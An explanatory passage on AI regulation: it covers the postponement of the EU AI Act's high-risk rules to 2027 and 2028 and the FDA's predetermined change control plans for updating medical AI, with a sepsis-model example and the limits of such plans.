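The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Cars come under separate vehicle-approval laws, so most of the rules would not apply directly to a robotaxi.

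In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical AI seek approval for changes in advance. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan", which lists the intended changes, explains how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining on recent records every year if the new version detects at least as many cases on a fixed test set.

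Such a plan speeds up the response to gradual changes that the maker expects. It helps less with an unmodelled phenomenon, because the maker has to describe a change to the model before knowing it will be needed. If a new disease required the sepsis model to use different measurements, the maker would probably need a new review. In the meantime, a hospital can still switch the alerts off, as Michigan's did in April 2020.
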